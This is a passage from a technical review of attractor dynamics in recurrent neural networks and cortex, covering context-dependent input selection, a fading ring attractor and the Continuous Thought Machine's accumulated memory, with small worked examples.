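Aitken and colleagues could predict these dimensions from the training data alone, by counting how often each word appeared in each class and finding how many independent patterns accounted for most of the variation. The prediction is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on the network's Jacobians. However, it gives only the number of totals a network keeps, and a set of chains could keep the same number. The evidence for attractors comes from the Jacobians. In the three-class networks, two slow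 patterns lay within the plane of fixed points, while nearly all the others faded within a few words.

A strong penalty on large weights during training could also reduce the dimension. Aitken and colleagues call a point fixed if it stays nearly still for about the length of an average document, so their claim, too, is about approximate attractors. Their main analysis does not measure non-normality or track stored totals through a long delay without input.

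### Selecting inputs by context

In an earlier and very influential neuroscience study, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) recorded neural activity from macaques that watched moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to judge either the motion or the colour. A recurrent network trained on the same task reproduced the main features of the recorded activity.

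Both signals entered the trained network in both contexts, but only the relevant one moved the network's state along a line of slow points. The context cue changed the left eigenvector, which determines how much of an input persists.

A three-unit network can do the same. The first unit holds the total, motion enters through the second, and colour enters through the third. The two contexts use different weights:

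$$W_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have the same eigenvalues and the same line of fixed points. The left eigenvector is $(1,1,0)$ in the motion context and $(1,0,1)$ in the colour context. In the motion context, a colour input of $(0,0,1)$ therefore fades without changing the total.

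Changing the inputs instead of the weights gives the same result. Suppose both links of 0.5 are always present, so that the left eigenvector is $(1,1,1)$ in both contexts. If colour enters as $(-1,0,1)$ when motion is relevant, its product with the left eigenvector is zero, so the colour signal fades. The third unit's activity is again 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A researcher who recorded only that unit could not tell which mechanism the network used.

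The monkey recordings are also consistent with more than one mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two linear models that described the recordings equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with context and briefly amplified the inputs. The other relied on subtle changes to the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) describes a framework that leads to a similar conclusion about existing recordings. Work with rats supports that framework and suggests that the mechanism may differ between individuals.

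This dispute is about how the cortex selects its inputs, so it doesn't undermine the analysis of the artificial network, whose eigenvectors researchers can calculate from its weights. But it means that a network reproducing cortical activity is weak evidence that the cortex uses the same mechanism.

Other results suggest that activity on such tasks involves more than movement along a line. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found linear accumulation in prefrontal cortex, followed by rotation. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, trained networks that had to remember the context through a delay of several seconds, and found both rotation and sequential activity. Neither result rules out a line attractor, because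 the line may hold the accumulated evidence while other patterns of activity change.

### A ring whose memory fades

In *Population coding and self-organized ring attractors in recurrent neural networks*, Kononov, Tiselko and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 800 rectified linear units to track a position on a circle from velocity signals. Half of the units received the velocity. The other half, the output units, represented the position by the location of a bump of activity. Training gave these output units the strong local connections typical of a ring attractor.

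To test the memory, Kononov and colleagues disconnected the output units from the rest of the network and started bumps at five positions. The bumps lasted for an extended period and then faded to zero. Kononov and colleagues call this "transient persistence" and say that these states are not attractors in the strict mathematical sense.

Fading is hard to avoid in this particular test. The isolated units follow

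$$h(t+1) = \text{ReLU}\big(W h(t)\big),$$

with no constant input, so halving the activity halves the next state too. If a bump shrinks by 1% per step at one size, it shrinks by 1% at every size and eventually vanishes. The complete network always receives some drive, since even a velocity of zero activates the input units tuned to zero. Such drive can prevent fading. For example, $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t)$ decays to 0, but $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) + 0.01$ settles at 1. A fairer test would run the complete network with a steady zero-velocity signal.

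Kononov and colleagues also examined feedback from the output units to the input units. They describe an ablation, but the comparison network was trained without the feedback pathway from the start. Its position estimate drifted more, and its isolated bumps faded sooner. The researchers suggest that feedback normally lets the input units help stabilize the bump.

The isolated test can't confirm this explanation, because it cuts the feedback loop in both networks. The difference in fading must come from the connections that each network learned among its output units. A loop of this kind *could* stabilize a memory, as a small example shows:

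$$o(t+1) = 0.9\,o(t) + 0.5\,i(t), \qquad i(t+1) = 0.2\,o(t).$$

The output unit $o$ has a time constant of only 9.5 steps on its own, but the two units together have eigenvalues of 1 and −0.1, so they form a line attractor. Testing the loop in the trained network would require removing the feedback after training and leaving all the other weights unchanged.

In another test, Kononov and colleagues shuffled the order of the output units, and integration collapsed. This shows that the input signals must match the ring's layout, but shuffling the stages of a chain would also destroy its memory.

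They report no fixed-point search, Jacobian eigenvalues or measure of non-normality. The evidence supports a long-lasting bump that velocity signals can move. The complete network has not yet been tested for a slow ring, and there is no evidence for a chain or a ghost.

### A network that keeps its memory elsewhere

The Continuous Thought Machine that Hannagan analysed also builds up information over time, but its neurons do not form a line attractor. The machine processes each image in 50 steps. Its predictions come from a running average of how pairs of neurons are active together:

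$$S(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} z(s)\,z(s)^\top,$$

where $z(s)$ is the neurons' activity at step $s$. The machine tracks only some of these pairs. It can also learn to discount old activity, but it barely does so within the 50 steps.

Hannagan froze this memory at individual steps and let the neurons run until they settled. He then restarted them 3,456 times from random states or from states from other images. Every run reached the same fixed point as the original state. On a line attractor, different starting states would generally have settled at different points, so this is strong evidence that the neurons' dynamics have no line attractor when the memory is frozen.

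Hannagan held two built-in memories fixed when he calculated the Jacobian, so its small eigenvalues describe only the part of the system that was free to change. They are not evidence that the whole system loses information quickly. The first memory is a running average, which gives an exact sum when multiplied by $t$, so the system has a perfect integrator before training begins. The second is a short history of its own inputs that each neuron receives, which acts as a delay line.

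Two interventions show that the decision depends on the accumulated memory. When Hannagan froze the neurons after step 10 but let the memory keep accumulating, final accuracy fell from 73% to 2–3%. When he fed the original states into the memory in random order, accuracy stayed at 72%. Accuracy therefore depends on the variety of states but not on their order, as one would expect from a sum. Hannagan is cautious about calling this evidence accumulation, because most of the rise in the machine's confidence came from the growing size of its output.

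Hannagan confirmed the machine's non-normal amplification by perturbing it along its most sensitive direction, but the role of that amplification remains unclear. Two smaller machines, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, were also non-normal, but perturbations along even their most sensitive direction typically shrank in a single step. They still classified 95% and 84% of their images correctly, so the design can work without transient amplification, at least on easier tasks.
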